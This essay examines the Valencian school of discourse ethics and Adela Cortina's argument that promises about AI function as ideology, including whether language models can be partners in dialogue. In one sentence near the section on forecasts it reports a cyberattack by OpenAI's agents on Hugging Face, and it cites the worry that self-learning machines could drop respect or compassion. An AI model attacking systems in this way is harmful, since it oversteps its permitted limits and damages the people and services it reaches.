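# The Valencian school of discourse ethics and its critique of AI ideology

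## The Valencian school and its version of discourse ethics

The Valencian school (*Escuela de Valencia*) is a group of Spanish moral and political philosophers who apply discourse ethics to practical fields such as medicine, business, education and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Discourse ethics is the theory that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free and equal discussion. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed it from the 1970s onward. The school's best-known member is Adela Cortina, an emeritus professor at the University of Valencia. In 2024 she published *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* ("Ethics or ideology of artificial intelligence?"), which argues that many promises about AI work as ideology. Her argument rests on a view of reason and language that she and her colleagues had been developing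 since the 1980s.

### Members and name

According to the Universitat de València's *Applied Ethics and Democracy Research Group* page, the group has worked together since 1991. Its original core was Cortina, Jesús Conill, Agustín Domingo and Domingo García-Marzá. Conill, who is Cortina's husband, now directs the group at Valencia. García-Marzá teaches at the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, as does Elsa González-Esteban, a younger member who works on business ethics. Other participants come from the Polytechnic University of Valencia and the University of Murcia. Étnor, a business-ethics foundation, supports the research. *Ética y democracia desde la razón cordial*, edited by González-Esteban, Siurana Aparisi and colleagues in 2019, collects 54 chapters by a wider circle of people linked to the group's graduate programmes. One of them, Patrici Calvo, later wrote about algorithms and democracy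 with García-Marzá.

The name "school" came from an observer. Sánchez Pachón, a secondary-school philosophy teacher sympathetic to the group, remarks in *La Escuela de Valencia*, an article written no earlier than 2009, that people were beginning to call the group by that name. The university's page uses the official title. Enrique Herreras, who belongs to the group, goes further in *El horizonte filosófico de Jürgen Habermas ante el siglo XXI*, a book review, and counts Cortina with the third generation of the Frankfurt School, the German tradition of critical social theory from which Habermas came. "School" suggests more unity than there is, since Cortina and Conill disagree about where moral criticism gets its authority.

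The group's questions came out of Spain's transition from dictatorship. In Martínez and Cortina's *Acte solemne d'investidura com a doctora honoris causa* (2022), the educationalist Miquel Martínez recalls that as Spain moved from a single official moral code to pluralism, people had little idea how to teach values to children whose parents disagreed about them. Cortina responded in *Ética mínima* (1986) by separating minimums from maximums. The minimums are demands of justice that everyone can make of everyone else. The maximums are conceptions of a happy life, which people may recommend to one another but not impose. To decide what counts as a minimum, she needed a test that favoured no one conception of happiness, and she took it from Apel and Habermas.

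### What a speaker vouches for

Apel and Habermas start from ordinary conversation. Someone who sincerely tells another person something makes several claims at once, which Habermas calls validity claims. A hearer who understands the warning "the ice is thin" can still dispute its truth (the ice is thick), its rightness (the speaker has no right to order people off the pond) or the speaker's truthfulness (she is lying to keep the pond to herself). By speaking, she implicitly commits herself to giving reasons on each point if asked.

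Habermas usually works with three validity claims, truth, rightness and truthfulness, to which Conill Sancho (2023), in *Ética discursiva e inteligencia artificial*, adds sense and authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* points out that he never showed there are exactly three, since people also reject remarks for other reasons, such as being too loud. Whether rightness belongs on the list matters far more than the number of claims, because the theory needs claims about what people ought to do to be open to reasons in much the same way as claims of fact. The philosopher Joseph Heath doubts that rightness is built into language like this, since one can understand a demand without knowing how it could be justified.

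Habermas bases his distinction between kinds of action on validity claims. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by offering claims that others are free to accept or reject. In instrumental action, an agent picks effective means to an end, and the action is strategic when the agent is trying to influence another person. The corresponding uses of reason have the same names. A doctor acts communicatively when she explains the risks of an operation and lets the patient accept or refuse, but strategically when she picks the wording most likely to produce a signature, even if every word is true.

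Habermas also claims that the communicative use of language is primary. A liar succeeds only because listeners take the words for honest ones, so strategic speech is parasitic on speech that aims at understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he failed to prove this, partly because he redefined the technical terms of the argument so that they already contained the conclusion. Heath thinks the conclusion can still be defended on the grounds that strategic calculation alone cannot account for the use of language. Critics add that Habermas tends to assume strategic agents are selfish, though they need not be. A trade union that bargains hard, for example, is acting both strategically and collectively.

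According to Conill Sancho, Cortina holds that the purpose inherent in language shows that communicative reason has primacy over strategic reason, and that the communicative use of language is therefore more valuable than the strategic use. The argument about liars is not enough to support this conclusion about value. Forgers depend on genuine banknotes, but that doesn't show that money is a good thing. The Valencians need a further premise about value, as they eventually acknowledge.

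### Principles D and U

When someone challenges a claim and people stop to argue it out, they enter what Habermas calls discourse. Under its rules, anyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce a new one, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use force, inside or outside the discussion, to stop others from doing so. Actual meetings seldom meet this standard, but Habermas argues that people who argue seriously already rely on such rules, which is why saying that someone was shouted down counts as a complaint.

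On this basis he formulated two principles.

- **D**, the discourse principle: a norm can claim validity only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of all those affected, as participants in a practical discourse.
- **U**, the principle of universalization: for a norm to be valid, all those affected must be able to accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of it can be expected to have for everyone's interests, and must prefer these to the effects of the known alternatives.

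D makes a norm's validity depend on possible agreement, and U specifies that the agreement must concern how people's interests would be affected if everybody followed the norm. Neither principle supplies any norms. If a village short of water considers a rule that gardens may be watered only after midnight, the principles determine whom the villagers should ask and what they should ask them, but not whether the rule is valid.

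In discourse ethics, people deciding on a norm need to ask those it affects. Immanuel Kant's test for moral rules, the categorical imperative, has each person consider whether she could will her own rule as a law for all. Habermas (1998) objected that Kant tacitly assumed everyone could imagine being in everyone else's situation. A councillor working alone may not think of the woman who cleans offices at night. Still, no actual discussion can include everyone affected by a norm, least of all people not yet born, so Habermas lets participants speak on behalf of the absent. Critics have objected that the more participants do this, the closer they come to Kant's solitary reasoner.

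Habermas revised both principles in the 1990s. He widened D to cover all norms of action, including legal ones, and made U the specifically moral principle, which he now treated as both necessary and sufficient for validity. He had hoped to derive U logically from the rules of discourse and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. Almost none of his followers or critics believe the derivation works, and Habermas himself retreated to presenting U as a hypothesis that best explains moral practice. Seyla Benhabib's alternative seems more honest. She proposed dropping U as redundant and openly adding two moral premises to D, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity.

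Apel made a stronger claim than Habermas, and the Valencians draw more on him on this point. A person who argues that arguments bind nobody contradicts herself, because in arguing she already treats arguments as binding. Apel thought such performative contradictions gave ethics an ultimate foundation, whereas Habermas thought they only help to identify the rules of discourse, from which no moral norms directly follow. Apel also concluded that every being capable of linguistic communication must be recognised as a person, because it is a possible partner in discussion. Cortina calls such a being a "valid interlocutor", one able to raise validity claims and defend them. This definition readily includes strangers and foreigners, but infants are a difficult case. The school later uses the same definition as its starting point for discussing machines.

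### Cordial reason and impure reason

Cortina argues that the discourse ethics she inherited explains which norms are valid but not why citizens would care about them or join the deliberation. Herreras calls this a motivational deficit and reports Cortina's worry that a purely procedural ethics would end up as a defective form of law, with rules but no courts. In *Ética de la razón cordial* (2007), Cortina proposes cordial reason, or *ethica cordis*, as a remedy. It keeps the discussion among those affected and adds feeling, character, values and virtues, which the founders had left in the background. At its centre is the capacity to esteem, to find some things attractive and others repellent. In a related article, Cortina (2007) writes that the bond between people who communicate includes the bond of argument and goes beyond it.

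As Sánchez Pachón puts it, nobody can be convinced by the better argument unless they are already drawn to truth or justice. After Habermas died in March 2026, Cortina (2026) ended her newspaper tribute, *La fecundidad de las Humanidades*, with a story he used to tell. Two days before his own death, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse told Habermas he now knew that our most basic value judgements come from compassion, our feeling for the pain of others.

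This is plausible as an account of motivation, but it is less clear whether it changes the theory of validity. If compassion only moves people to take part in a discussion whose results U would still judge, cordial reason adds a useful psychology but leaves the ethics unchanged. If compassion also helps to decide which norms are valid, the theory needs a way to settle disagreements between people who feel differently, and argument seems to be the only one available. Feminist critics had already accused Habermas of neglecting care for particular people. His defenders replied that taking up other people's perspectives properly means attending to those people as they are, and much of what Cortina adds could be read as an explanation of what "properly" involves.

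Conill amends discourse ethics more deeply, opposing "impure reason" to Kant's pure reason. He argues that people always reason from within a body, a language and a history, and that ethics has to begin by interpreting that experience. He draws on Friedrich Nietzsche and on the hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation) of Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer. He writes that we are always in experience, even when we are not reasoning or in dialogue. In his later work, he also finds a source of freedom in what he calls bodily intimacy, the inner life of a creature that feels as it thinks.

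### Critical hermeneutics

Both philosophers call their method in applied ethics "critical hermeneutics". The ethicist examines each field of social life to discover how a shared principle already operates there, in a form specific to that field. In 1993, Cortina rejected both deducing rules for a field, such as hospital care, from a principle such as U and generalising from decisions made in that field.

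In medicine, for example, the inquiry begins with the purpose of the practice, which is the patient's health, and with the habits good practitioners need. It also covers the technical means and the law. The next question is whether those affected count as valid interlocutors. Informed consent, for instance, closely resembles the discourse principle. The critical part matters because practices can go bad. A profession that has long treated patients as children will have traditions that reflect this, and interpreting those traditions without criticizing them would only spell them out more clearly.

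The most searching criticism of the method comes from Llorca Albareda's master's thesis at the Complutense University of Madrid, *Análisis y reconstrucción de la idea filosófica de ética aplicada* (2021). Llorca Albareda argues that Cortina never developed critical hermeneutics much beyond her short definition, and that Conill's version is too abstract to use. The charge against Cortina is fair but a little overstated, since the thesis itself describes her stages of analysis and the ethics committees she wants to carry them out. She does leave vague how the principle and the practice are supposed to correct each other, and which gives way when they conflict.

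The charge against Conill is more serious. If criticism grows entirely out of a community's own experience, what guarantees that it will ever amount to more than grumbling? Cortina can answer that the discourse principle judges the community from outside. Conill wanted to do without such a standpoint, yet Llorca Albareda catches him writing in 2003 that one must reveal "the moment of the unconditioned". The 2023 article bears this out, for there Conill insists on a validity that cannot be reduced to whatever norms happen to be in force. (The further complaint that he neglects applied ethics is weaker: he wrote a whole book on ethics and economics.)

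### Three interests behind knowledge

The school's critique of AI relies heavily on another idea it took from Habermas. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), he argued that deep-seated human interests shape what counts as knowledge, so inquiry is never a neutral record of facts.

| Interest | What it seeks | Typical form of inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Control over objectified processes | Empirical and natural sciences |
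| Practical | Mutual understanding and orientation in action | History and the interpretive disciplines |
| Emancipatory | Autonomy, freedom from constraints that only look natural | Critical self-reflection |

"Practical" here has its older philosophical sense and refers to how people should live together. A hydrologist who predicts floods legitimately serves the technical interest. Problems arise when one kind of question is treated as another. Hydrology can help answer whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, but it can't determine whose homes should be flooded. An expert who calls the outcome an objective necessity removes it from discussion.

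Habermas developed this point the same year in an essay on technology and science as "ideology". Marcuse had claimed that technical reason inherently embodies domination. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas argued instead that people both work on nature and deal with one another through shared norms, and that neither activity can be reduced to the other. On his view, technology becomes ideological only when technical answers displace public decisions about how to live. In her 2022 Barcelona lecture, Cortina applied Habermas's phrase to digital platforms, whose users, she said, become instruments of the market or the state without noticing.

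The Valencians do not always distance themselves from Marcuse as Habermas did. Conill Sancho describes technical reason as guided by an interest in "dominio", a word that covers both mastery of a process and domination of people. A reader who misses this ambiguity can take any piece of engineering for an exercise of power over somebody. It is more defensible to make that claim only about particular cases, with evidence of who decided and who had a chance to object.

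### A commitment beyond proof

The oldest objection to discourse ethics is that it tests norms by a procedure that already favours equality and uncoerced agreement, and those values themselves need justification. The German philosopher Hans Albert held that any attempt at ultimate justification ends in an infinite regress, a circle, or an arbitrary stop. He named this trilemma after Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The Spanish philosopher Javier Muguerza used the same baron to mock the ideal community of speakers.

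Apel answered that Albert was thinking only of deducing statements from other statements. The presuppositions of argument are not deduced this way, since any proof of them would already use them, yet we cannot deny them without contradicting ourselves. This is a good reply to anyone who is arguing, but not to someone who refuses to argue or prefers to negotiate from strength. It also doesn't show that someone who must treat others as equals in a seminar has to do so in a factory.

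To bridge that gap, Habermas relied increasingly on an account of how modern societies learn, over time, to settle moral questions by impartial reasons. Amy Allen, who criticizes him from within critical theory, objects that this account ranks European modernity highest by a standard Europeans created. Conill Sancho still appeals to this kind of moral learning, so the objection also applies to the Valencian school.

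He concedes the main point, though. He writes that a valid procedure presupposes some basic valuation, such as human dignity or rational agreement, and in the end a personal choice. He quotes Apel in support, saying that it always takes "a commitment that cannot be proved" to put reason into practice through a good will. He adds that this commitment differs from a mere taste because it remains open to constant criticism.

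This concession limits the school's critique of technology. Apel's argument applies to an executive who argues in public that efficiency should decide how people live, because he has offered reasons, but not to a company that builds and sells the product without arguing for it. Against such a company, the Valencians can only defend the value of dialogue itself, to people who may not share that value.

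## Cortina's argument that promises about AI serve as ideology

AI companies argue in public, at least about the future, and Cortina's *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2024) is largely about the forecasts that surround their products. The first two of its twelve chapters cover what makes us human and a division of AI into three types, and the third is about whether transhumanism is a forecast or an ideology. Four chapters on trustworthy AI, robots and the limits of personhood follow, then one on freedom, three on public language and one on education. In its synopsis, the publisher, Paidós (2024), puts the accusation as a question, asking whether people are passing off as science something that isn't, in order to attract investment or win the contest for world power.

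Cortina (2022) made this accusation before the book, in *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*, an article that grew from a talk she gave in May 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, she had in mind AI that played chess, helped with diagnoses and scored loan applications.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, her reasoning runs as follows.

1. Science reaches only as far as possible experience. A claim that no experience could check may be true, but it is not scientific.
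2. People who speak with the authority of science owe the public truthfulness. A heading in the book's third chapter makes this the first ethical duty of the technosciences, meaning sciences bound up with the technology they produce: they must not deceive.
3. Some forecasters promise general AI (a system that can solve problems of every kind, as people can), the end of death, or a species superior to ours. They present these things as science, without a sufficient basis.
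4. The promises bring their promoters investment, prestige and power.
5. Ideology is a distorted picture of reality that serves the interests of the powerful. The promises therefore work as ideology.
6. Citizens who believe the promises cannot deliberate properly about what technology is for, so the promoters end up deciding.

Cortina takes the first step of her argument from Kant, who showed that reason contradicts itself when it makes claims about the whole of reality, such as whether the world has a cause. She uses a Greek phrase, *metabasis eis allo genos*, for the illegitimate crossing from one domain into another. Newton made such a crossing when he explained space by appealing to God. She thinks transhumanists make one when they move from real advances, such as longer lives and better machines, to immortality and superintelligence, or even to general AI.

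The comparison with Kant doesn't quite work, because a prediction that death will end by 2045 can be checked in 2045, whereas no observation can settle whether the world had a first cause. A dated forecast stays within possible experience, and its most likely fault is overconfidence. Cortina makes the point better in the same article, where she allows people to sketch futures as guiding ideas as long as they don't present them as established fact.

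### From Marx to Habermas to the platforms

Cortina draws on Marx and the Frankfurt School to link promises to power. Marx treated science and technology as productive forces, part of how a society makes what it needs. Habermas argued in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968) that they had also come to justify domination. Cortina applies this to the pharmaceutical industry and to powerful platforms, which in her view use public opinion and social media to win resources. In an interview with Pascual (2024) for *El País*, she gave the example of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a technology director at Google, who says that we will have done away with death by 2048. She called this ideology in the traditional sense and said it was dangerous because it rests on the authority of science, so people take it seriously.

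Habermas's charge can hold even when the experts are right. A hydrologist who calls the flooding of a valley an objective necessity may be exactly right about the water levels and still be open to Habermas's charge. Cortina includes distortion in her definition of ideology, so her charge holds only if the forecasters are wrong or at least lack good grounds. She often makes both charges together, but one can be right even if the other is wrong.

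She also conflates ideology with deceit, as when she writes that a scientific utopia is simply a deception. Deceivers know they are deceiving, whereas ideology works best through people who believe it. Kurzweil published his best-known book on the subject in 2005 and still defends its forecasts. If he believes them, a discourse ethicist can dispute whether what he says is true, but not whether he is truthful.

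### Three attitudes, and the superior species

In her 2026 lecture *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, Cortina distinguishes three attitudes that she traces back to the birth of AI. Catastrophists regard AI as the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity. Enthusiasts promise a paradise without illness, ageing or death. The prudent, among whom she clearly belongs, want a local and global ethical framework that would spread AI's advantages to all human beings and to nature. In *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, a magazine piece presenting the book, Cortina (2025) remarks that the fearful and the enthusiastic both asked for an ethics of AI, though for opposite reasons. She calls the fear "frankenfobia", after Frankenstein's monster.

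The classification sorts catastrophists and enthusiasts by what they expect from AI, but the prudent by what they want done about it. An engineer who expects superintelligence within ten years and therefore wants strict rules has no obvious place in it.

Transhumanism is Cortina's main example of enthusiasm. Her 2022 article uses the philosopher Antonio Diéguez's definition of it as the attempt to transform human beings substantially by applying technology to them directly. *Deus ex machina* (Sacristán, 2025) distinguishes this from posthumanism, which goes further by making enhancement a moral obligation and looking forward to a new species that might displace us. Cortina distinguishes a biological branch of transhumanism, which would work through genes and drugs, from a cybernetic one, which would merge people with machines or move minds into them. She deals only with the cybernetic branch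 here, having written about biological enhancement elsewhere. Some transhumanists, such as James Hughes, want the state to make sure that everyone benefits. Cortina asks whether these transhumanists have ethical grounds for this or are repeating what is politically correct.

Against the superior species, Cortina has four arguments:

- It would divide rational beings into masters and slaves, and the slaves could never revolt. The Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could at least choose the human world, with its suffering and death.
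- Nobody could count on the new beings' values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom advised building good values into them, but machines that learned on their own might drop respect or compassion and adopt others.
- No evidence shows that anyone can build them, so the promise looks like a lure for funding.
- The money would do more good against war, poverty and injustice.

Only the third of these depends on the forecasts being baseless. The argument about values becomes more pressing if the forecasts are sound, and it closely resembles the worry that leads many AI researchers to call for caution. Cortina concludes that building an enigmatic and irreversible society can never be a moral duty. That conclusion would still hold if superintelligence arrived, so it is a stronger basis for her critique than the claim that superintelligence won't come.

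### The disagreement with Kate Crawford

Kate Crawford, who studies the social and material effects of AI, says in *Atlas of AI* that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. She describes it as physical, made of natural resources, fuel, labour and infrastructure. She argues that it serves interests that already dominate because it takes so much capital to build.

Cortina quotes the passage at length and replies that it misses the point. She argues that needing workers and electricity to build something doesn't make it material, and certainly doesn't make it less artificial. She is right that it is still artificial, just as a cathedral is artificial even though its stone came from a quarry. Her claim about "material" is less convincing, because a model needs running chips and electricity whenever it answers a question, long after its makers have finished building it.

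Like Crawford, Cortina condemns the miserable wages of the people who supervise AI systems, the renewed colonisation of poorer countries and the plundering of the planet. She also accepts that AI certifies existing power, though she wants to treat that as a separate problem. She agrees that AI is not intelligent, but for a different reason from Crawford's, which is that intelligence needs a biological body.

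Crawford and Cortina still differ on where to look for ideology. Crawford looks at who pays for the systems and whom they serve, while Cortina looks mostly at what people say about them. If every forecast came true, Cortina would lose a premise, but Crawford's critique would not change. Later in the same lecture, though, Cortina comes closer to Crawford. She says that technology increasingly shapes people's needs and desires to suit what companies and politicians want to promote, so nobody can call it neutral.

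### Freedom and ready-made answers

People who take a forecast for fate have nothing left to decide, so Cortina goes on in the book to attack technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. Her chapter on freedom begins with Oedipus and then turns to what she calls the imperialist eagerness of triumphant sciences to deny freedom.

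Cortina also describes an everyday version, algorithmic determinism, in which people give up their freedom by adopting the solutions that algorithms offer without reflection or criticism. Nothing forces a loan officer to turn down an applicant with a low score, but if she does so every time without opening the file, the score effectively determines the outcome. Cortina told Pascual that people like comfort and that a ready-made result is tempting. In her view, a person must answer for the final decision even when an algorithm supplies the result.

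This is a sound rule about responsibility, but it is out of date as a description, because software agents now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step. Cortina partly accepts this, since in the same interview she welcomed ethical codes that would let vehicles and care robots make decisions without a human always nearby.

There is also some tension with her remark in the book that the world of AI is already irreversible and that people must learn to live in it intelligently, since a determinist could say the same. She presumably means that AI will not go away but that its uses remain open. She needs to develop this distinction further, because people who want to stop a particular system altogether will want to know whether that option is open too.

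### The eclipse of communicative reason

The phrase "eclipse of communicative reason" in the book's subtitle echoes *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) by Max Horkheimer, a member of the Frankfurt School's first generation. Horkheimer thought that reasoning about means had driven out reasoning about ends. In her tribute to Habermas, Cortina credits his theory of communicative action with finding the way out of this problem, but she now worries that the way out is closing.

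Platforms have multiplied the channels through which people could build a democratic "we". But Cortina writes that connecting people isn't enough for communication, which requires truthful speech. She thinks truthfulness, the opposite of lying, is in more danger than truth, the opposite of error. Liars seldom face serious consequences, and she mentions the huge sum that Fox paid the voting-machine company Dominion as a rare exception. People also have to make decisions too fast to check whether a report is honest, a deepfake or the work of ChatGPT. She doesn't mainly blame the machines, which for now are products of our intellect, though she asks whether that will still be true tomorrow.

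She told Bensadon (2025), in *Adela Cortina*, that the eclipse consists in talking only about how to do things and never about what they are for, so that people lose the capacity for common projects and the weakest always lose. This failing is separate from dishonesty. A hospital meeting about waiting lists can be honest without ever asking which patients should come first, and an election campaign can be dishonest even if it is all about ultimate values.

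The term "eclipse" also implies that public discourse was once better. Cortina gives examples of present dishonesty but doesn't compare them with the past, and Habermas was already describing the decay of the public sphere in 1962. She is more persuasive about the mechanism. In a February 2025 lecture, *¿Pueden ser personas los sistemas inteligentes?*, Cortina (2025) argues that sensationalism about AI is no accident, because platforms compete for attention and want to keep users captive. Careful speakers are at a disadvantage where exaggeration earns attention, even if nobody tries to silence them.

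### Do the forecasts have a basis?

Cortina notes that many researchers who expect machines to surpass us attract millions in investment. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not show that the claims are false. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but the trial determines whether it does. Investors who act on these forecasts may even make them come true, since their money pays for the chips and the researchers.

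At their best, forecasters measure something that has grown steadily and extend the trend. Kurzweil did this with information technology, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, now measures progress in AI itself. Its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would multiply it by ten, to roughly seven working weeks. The trend may break, and the tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. Still, such a forecast can turn out wrong and its data are open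 to inspection, as Cortina asks of science.

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 support the same conclusion. A solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was already in the news by September, when *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades* (Villarreal, 2026) surveyed Spanish experts' views of the alarm about AI. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In December, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reports, Anthropic published a counterexample found by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

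In 2022 Cortina classed all existing AI as "special" intelligence. Her best-known example was the chess computer Deep Blue. Models that both write software and settle open questions in mathematics don't fit that class. She defined general AI as AI that can solve general problems, and by that definition her claim that forecasts of it lack a sufficient basis no longer holds.

Cortina's reply is that machines without bodies only simulate understanding. At a conference in Cartagena in October 2026, according to *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* (2026), she said that AI cannot define which ends are worth pursuing "because it is not intelligent", and that only human beings are. In 2022 she had written of the intelligences of animals and even plants, and had defined intelligence broadly as the capacity to pursue goals, plan, foresee consequences and use tools. The narrower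 definition protects her thesis by making capability irrelevant, but the forecasters were predicting capability, such as producing a correct proof, which doesn't depend on whether the system understood anything.

Cortina's point about ends holds up better. METR's evaluators chose the tasks, and a model's success at them doesn't show that it can judge which problems are worth solving.

Of the other forecasts, superintelligence has gained some support. In a second report of November 2026, on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This makes systems well beyond human ability a serious possibility, but does not establish when they might arrive. The forecast of immortality has gained almost no support, and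 Cortina's scepticism about it stands. AI may speed up medical research, but its success with theorems and software does not show that anyone can halt ageing or move a mind into a machine. Greater capability also does not show that a new species would be morally better than ours. Villarreal mentions a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face, which shows that capable systems can still behave badly.

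### Warnings as well as promises

Cortina wrote about people who promise paradise, but in 2026 AI companies and their staff also warned about AI. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to back an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting governments block risky training. The same month Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

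Some Spanish experts interpret such alarm much as Cortina interprets the promises. Villarreal reports on a press meeting whose speakers included Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher Cortina often cites. The headline describes the panic as distraction, marketing and an escape from responsibility. This suspicion is reasonable when the alarm comes from executives. A product that frightens its own makers sounds powerful, and rules that a rich company can afford to follow may keep out poorer rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

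The theory that warnings are marketing fits the employees less well. Those who ask a government to slow down their own industry are putting their income at risk, and they are unlikely to be doing it to attract investment. If promises and warnings both count as marketing, nothing a company says could count against the theory, so the critics would have to describe what an honest warning would look like.

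Discourse ethics suggests testing whether the people affected can examine the reasons, and the companies do worse on this test. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its report on the company, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the public must still take both the promise and the warning largely on trust.

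## Whether an AI system can be a partner in dialogue

Examining reasons in public requires people who can offer reasons, dispute them and answer for them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce reasons on almost any subject, and some philosophers therefore count them as speakers too. Cortina rejected this in her 2026 lecture to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences. She granted that language models easily pass the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine's answers from a person's, but she denied that they are valid interlocutors, whom others would have to recognise as persons.

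### The participant's standpoint

Cortina's main argument is based on the difference between observing people and taking part in a conversation with them. She holds that a partner in dialogue must be able to speak as a participant, in the first person. A neighbour who borrows a ladder and says "I'll bring it back" gives the owner grounds for complaint if he doesn't. Someone who says "He'll probably bring the ladder back" is speaking as an observer, in the third person, and if the neighbour keeps the ladder, that person has made a wrong prediction but broken no promise. According to Cortina, anyone who speaks as a participant reveals a bond with other subjects, and she thinks this bond makes the moral world possible. Following Habermas, she adds that objective knowledge depends on it too.

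In her view machines cannot take this standpoint. They are therefore instruments, and human beings alone must decide where they want to go.

Language models write "I" constantly, so Cortina must mean that there is nobody behind the word to take on the commitment. An answering machine can also play the message "I can't come to the phone" without committing anybody, except perhaps its owner. But Cortina introduces dialogue as the place where we discover whether a system is really autonomous or only functions as if it were, and then says that machines cannot take the participant's standpoint because they are not really autonomous. Her reason assumes we already know what the dialogue was supposed to help us discover.

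Later in the lecture she says, more carefully, that the question is still under discussion but that there is not enough basis to attribute consciousness, intentions or reciprocity to language models. This is a defensible reading of the evidence, but it doesn't show that a machine could never be a partner in dialogue, and new evidence could overturn it.

### Functional autonomy and agency without intelligence

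Cortina distinguishes functional from moral autonomy, citing *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. A car that chooses its own route has functional autonomy because it operates without a driver. Someone has moral autonomy if she can bind herself by reasons and answer for what she does, and this gives her what Kant called dignity rather than a price. Cortina draws the distinction because people had begun to speak of "autonomous weapons" and "electronic persons". Such terms might lead them to give machines the respect owed to people, or to blame machines for what people did.

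Wallach and Allen placed machines on a scale according to how independently they operate and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. "Functional morality" falls somewhere between simple safety features and full moral agency. Cortina turns this scale into a sharp boundary, which may be right but doesn't follow from Wallach and Allen's account.

Cortina also borrows the phrase "agency without intelligence" from the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. Such an agent starts with a program, then acts without further intervention and can modify the program as it learns, but it has no consciousness or moral sense. Floridi sees AI as a practical revolution rather than a cognitive one, because engineers have found ways to get things done without the intelligence that people need to do them. Cortina concludes that a driverless car that kills someone cannot be guilty, so its makers have to build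 sound ethical standards into it beforehand.

This fits badly with calling the same systems instruments. A hammer does not modify itself or keep working when no one is holding it. Someone who gives a task to an agent has less control over what happens next than someone who uses a tool, and calling the agent an instrument obscures that difference.

### The body and the moral sense

In the first chapter of her 2024 book, Cortina asks what it takes to hear a moral demand. She begins with H. G. Wells's novel *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), in which Moreau uses surgery to turn animals into "humanimals". A reciter drills them every day in a law of humanity, which forbids them to walk on all fours or hunt people. But the creatures kill Moreau and return to the jungle. Cortina suggests they never understood the law, because understanding it takes a human body and a moral sense closely tied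 to it. She thinks people who program moral rules into machines are attempting something similar.

Cortina draws on Kant, who lists moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself as natural predispositions in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Nobody can have a duty to acquire them, because a being that lacked them could not recognise a duty. On Cortina's account, the moral law makes an act obligatory, and the predispositions, which she compares to antennae, let a person notice the obligation and then obey or ignore it. She also quotes Darwin, who considered conscience by far the most important difference between humans and the lower animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal finds building blocks of morality, such as empathy and a dislike of unfair treatment, in chimpanzees, but Cortina answers that conscience requires more than these.

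Kant's point explains how a system could state every moral rule correctly without being moved by any of them, much as someone born without a sense of smell can learn which foods smell bad. It doesn't show that the capacity to be moved by moral rules requires a biological body. Kant thought the moral law bound all rational beings, human or not. Darwin traced conscience to social instincts, the approval of others, reason, self-interest, religious feeling, instruction and habit. Instruction and approval have rough counterparts in the way developers train a model, though social instincts have no obvious one. Moreau's creatures had living bodies, so if the novel is evidence of anything, it suggests that a biological body isn't enough to provide that capacity.

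Cortina's other example from fiction, Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, supports her argument even less well. Its narrator, Charlie, buys a manufactured human called Adam, who cannot understand a lie. Cortina concludes that nobody can survive in our world without being able to tell truthfulness from deceit. Adam does come to harm because of a lie. He reports a woman who lied to a court to avenge a friend, and Charlie smashes him with a hammer. But in a long speech near the end, which Cortina calls decisive, the character Alan Turing condemns Charlie for trying to destroy a conscious being.

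### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's case

Cortina's main opponents in the lecture are Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, and David Gunkel, a professor of communication studies in Illinois. In *Communicative AI* (2025), they argue that the distinction between persons and things has held for 2,000 years and that language models hardly fit either category. They say the models are not persons but differ from other objects because they talk to us. The book prints a tombstone for "logocentrism", the view that words get their meaning and authority from a living speaker who knows what they are about.

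Cortina objects that ChatGPT understands nothing of what it says. Her opponents Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had already granted something close to this in the opening chapter of *Communicative AI*, where they say that computers do not understand language in the way people do. A system can produce meaningful text by exploiting the fact that some sequences of words are more likely than others, without knowing what any of the text means.

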